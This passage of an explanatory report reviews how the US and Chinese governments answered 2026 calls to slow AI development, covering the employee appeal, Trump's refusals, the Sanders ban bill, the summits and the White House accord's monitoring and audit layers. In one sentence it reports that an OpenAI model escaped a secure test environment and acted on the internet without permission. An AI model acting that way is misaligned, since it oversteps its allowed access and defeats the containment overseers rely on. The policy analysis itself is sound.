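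China has made no such offer either. Xi could propose a mutual halt at any time, and the *Qiushi* article would give him the justification. A hawk can take his silence as a sign that he doesn't want one. But the country that is behind has good reason not to propose a halt first, since asking its rival to stop can look like admitting it can't catch up.

Amodei doubts that China would join a pause, but neither he nor the campaigners can cite a case of China refusing one. To find out whether China would agree, the United States would have to offer terms that a Chinese leader could defend at home, such as equal limits, inspections in both countries, and chips in return for verified compliance. If China rejected those terms, hawks would have much better evidence than they have now that it won't agree to a pause.

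## What had governments done by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had agreed to halt or slow AI development. The American government had a voluntary accord with six companies. The two presidents had discussed a channel for talking about AI safety and, according to press reports, some "minimum guardrails". In July, people inside the AI companies had asked Washington for more than this.

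### The July statement

That month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short appeal to the American government. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The world might need more time, they said, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

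The signers were asking for the means to slow down in case they were needed later, and did not have to think that anyone should slow down yet. This makes the appeal much weaker than the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, and may explain why Dario Amodei signed it even though he had not signed the Statement. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

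Some signers added comments in a personal capacity, and these show how much the group disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted an actual slowdown, and thought it needed coordination because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved.

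The international effort that the employees requested is one of the most modest proposals from people who worry about the race. The US government could have paid for research into inspection methods, for example, without accepting any limit on American companies. Nothing it had announced by December 2026 amounted to the effort the employees requested.

### A resignation, and agreement among rivals

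Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) dates his resignation to 9 September and reports that he feared Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

On Saturday 12 September, while Coxon's warning was still spreading, Amodei published his essay in favour of slower development. The heads of rival companies responded the same day. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work.

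Nobody signed anything that weekend. The only definite commitment concerned evaluators, who would let outsiders see what a company was doing but would not slow it down. The Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that the leading companies could slow their work at any time. Competition, hoped-for profits and the prospect of record share sales all discouraged them from doing so. But Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, which removed one excuse for delay.

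Even so, the endorsements changed the debate. When the Future of Life Institute released its Statement eleven months earlier, the heads of the leading companies did not sign it. Now several were publicly asking for slower progress, and Altman was suggesting that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

### Trump's refusal

Trump turned them down on Monday 14 September. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post that the only "guardrails" the country needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress". China's foreign ministry criticised the American debate the same day.

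Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, reports that he compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in".

The first remark leaves some room for MIRI's plan, which begins with a bargain between two governments and gives the United States a veto. The second rules the plan out, because any halt would rein AI in. Trump's own officials had already reined it in once, during the summer, when they put what Prescott calls "dramatic restrictions" around the release of Anthropic's Fable model. They quickly lifted the restrictions, but they evidently had some way to hold a model back when they wanted to.

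### The proposed ban in Congress

The day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would give campaigners most of what they want from the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no provision like the Statement's for lifting it once scientists and the public are satisfied
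- a temporary pause in the development of the most advanced AI, until a new federal department has written safety rules
- federal approval before a company may deploy an advanced system
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have Cabinet rank, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

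The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which is close to the usual meaning. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition would cover a system that was dangerous in a few ways and mediocre in others, which the Statement's definition would miss. But it would be hard to enforce, because nobody can safely test whether a machine can overthrow humanity. A regulator would have to test for smaller abilities, such as whether a system can break into computers or copy itself, and then judge what it might do with them.

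Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

If Congress passed the bill, the United States would pause first. A new department would need to hire staff before it could write any rules, so the pause might easily outlast an American lead of six to nine months. China could then catch up unless it also slowed down. Sanders has separately called for an AI treaty with China, which would deal with that problem. Together, the two proposals resemble the AI Futures Project's advice to pause first and then negotiate. But only a president can negotiate a treaty,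 and two-thirds of the senators voting must then approve it.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If both chambers don't pass it before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as leading progressives "drawing a line in the sand", and such a bill can do little more for now.

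### Trump and Xi in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit the next day, 24 September. Expectations were already low. On 14 September the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had made a mixed forecast, and its full title adds "Don't count them out either". Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off. He said Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two governments had not yet settled basic matters such as which models to test, how to test them, and what role the state should play.

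Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also thought that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had "plenty to talk about". Their agenda is narrower than the campaigners', since it takes the race as given and tries to make it safer. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, mentioned two subjects of this kind to Forlini: a promise not to turn AI into a weapon, and principles to stop criminals or terrorists from using it against banks and infrastructure. Governments could agree on such things without deciding whether superintelligence is near. But a deal about misuse would leave out the danger that most worries people who expect automated AI research in 2027.

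Trump's team announced an AI dialogue and a hotline before the visit, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders had agreed to the channel. China had confirmed much less. Prescott cites a report in *WIRED* that the hotline lacked Trump's approval and any "explicit sign-on from China", whose officials had been noncommittal. The hotline may be only an arrangement for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier to call each other in a crisis.

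After the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He had given his UN speech two days earlier, so he almost certainly meant that neither government should add controls, although his words taken literally describe a halt. Only Trump said this was China's view, and it fits poorly with what Xi said two months later.

Prescott harshly criticized the summit. The heads of the American AI companies came to the White House during Xi's visit for a state dinner, not for talks about guardrails. The same week, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. One of them had escaped a secure test environment and acted on the internet without permission, and the company said it would resume training only after adding safeguards. Prescott wrote that if a worse incident happens before governments act, people will remember the summit as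 "a fatal blunder" by Trump, Xi and the industry.

The charge of a missed chance seems right for measures smaller than a slowdown. If Triolo was right about the groundwork, the two presidents could not have signed a slowdown that week even if both had wanted one. But detailed proposals for a working hotline already existed, and a hotline would have committed neither side to any limit. Prescott also thinks that an understanding could help even if the two countries only took similar steps in parallel, which would be much easier to achieve than a treaty.

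### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, days after Xi's visit, Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is the only signed agreement to come out of the autumn's events, and China had no part in it.

The term "super intelligence" in the title is misleading. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord therefore applies to the most advanced models that companies train and sell today. It does not prohibit the kind of system that Sanders wants to ban, or even mention it as a separate category.

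Mascellino sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

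The first layer is useful to opponents of a race because it covers a system before its release. Competent auditors might also produce some of the evidence that a later agreement with China would need, if the companies show them everything.

But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies can race to build more powerful AI. A company could discover that its newest model was misaligned, fix that fault, satisfy the auditor and begin training a stronger model the same week, all without breaking the accord. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

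The signers disagreed about how much they had done. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, and described it as something "the whole industry could come to". But David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. The accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

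The original text had no dates. Trump's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
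| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't show whether the audits will be good. The companies choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

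### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, five days after the marchers in San Francisco asked them for a treaty. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but nobody has published a list of them. The agreement would be a small shift for Trump, who in September had wanted to be the only guardrail.

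Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. His administration now uses the term for all AI, so the remark is weak evidence that they talked about machines that outperform humans at everything, rather than chatbots, chips or drones.

In public, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast in its headline. Xi's words are the best evidence of what China supports, and they include no promise to slow down. But they make it harder to believe Trump's claim in September that China, too,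 wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account. Xi's call for human control is consistent with it but does not mention weapons.

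Its scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke of military decisions in general, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an understanding about major ones and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. A rule for all military decisions would affect every drone that picks its own target, while a rule for major ones might add little to the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either version could prevent an accidental war but would not affect how fast companies build more capable AI.

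The most concrete step around the meeting came just before it, when the United States tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### How much of the demand did governments meet?

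MIRI never expected the two governments to accept its whole agreement at once, so the early steps its researchers suggested are a fairer standard for judging the year's results.

| Step on MIRI's path | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets | None announced |
| Secure lines between senior officials | Announced in September, with its form and China's consent unclear |
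| Confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems | None announced |
| Warnings of large training runs | None announced |
| Binding limits on training, with inspections | None announced; Trump opposes global rules |

At best, the two governments had half completed one of the five steps. The understanding about military decisions isn't one of them, though it might build some of the trust that the other steps require.

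No government had ordered a halt. The nearest thing to one was OpenAI's unilateral decision, after an accident, to temporarily stop training its most capable models. By Lifland's estimates, delaying a single training run gains only days.

The United States and China were not jointly limiting the pace of AI development either. American chip controls may slow China, as Amodei wants, but they leave American companies free to go as fast as they can. Washington has not publicly offered to lift the controls in return for both countries slowing down.

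The outcome was therefore much closer to no limit at all. No federal law restricts how large a model an American company may train or how quickly it may train the next one. Accelerationists got nearly everything they wanted in the United States, except the chip sales to China that some of them favour. As of December, the only limits are the promised audits, which depend on companies keeping their word, and whatever the guardrails turn out to be.

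During 2026, company heads went from avoiding the subject to endorsing a slowdown, members of Congress proposed a ban, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two summits within eight weeks. This was real progress, and a campaigner could argue that politics moved faster than these results suggest. Treaties often begin with vague statements, but officials would still have to turn them into limits and inspections, which is slow even when both sides want it.

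The shortest forecasts leave little time for that. The companies' boards are due to hold their first reviews by the end of January 2027, a month before the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's full model.
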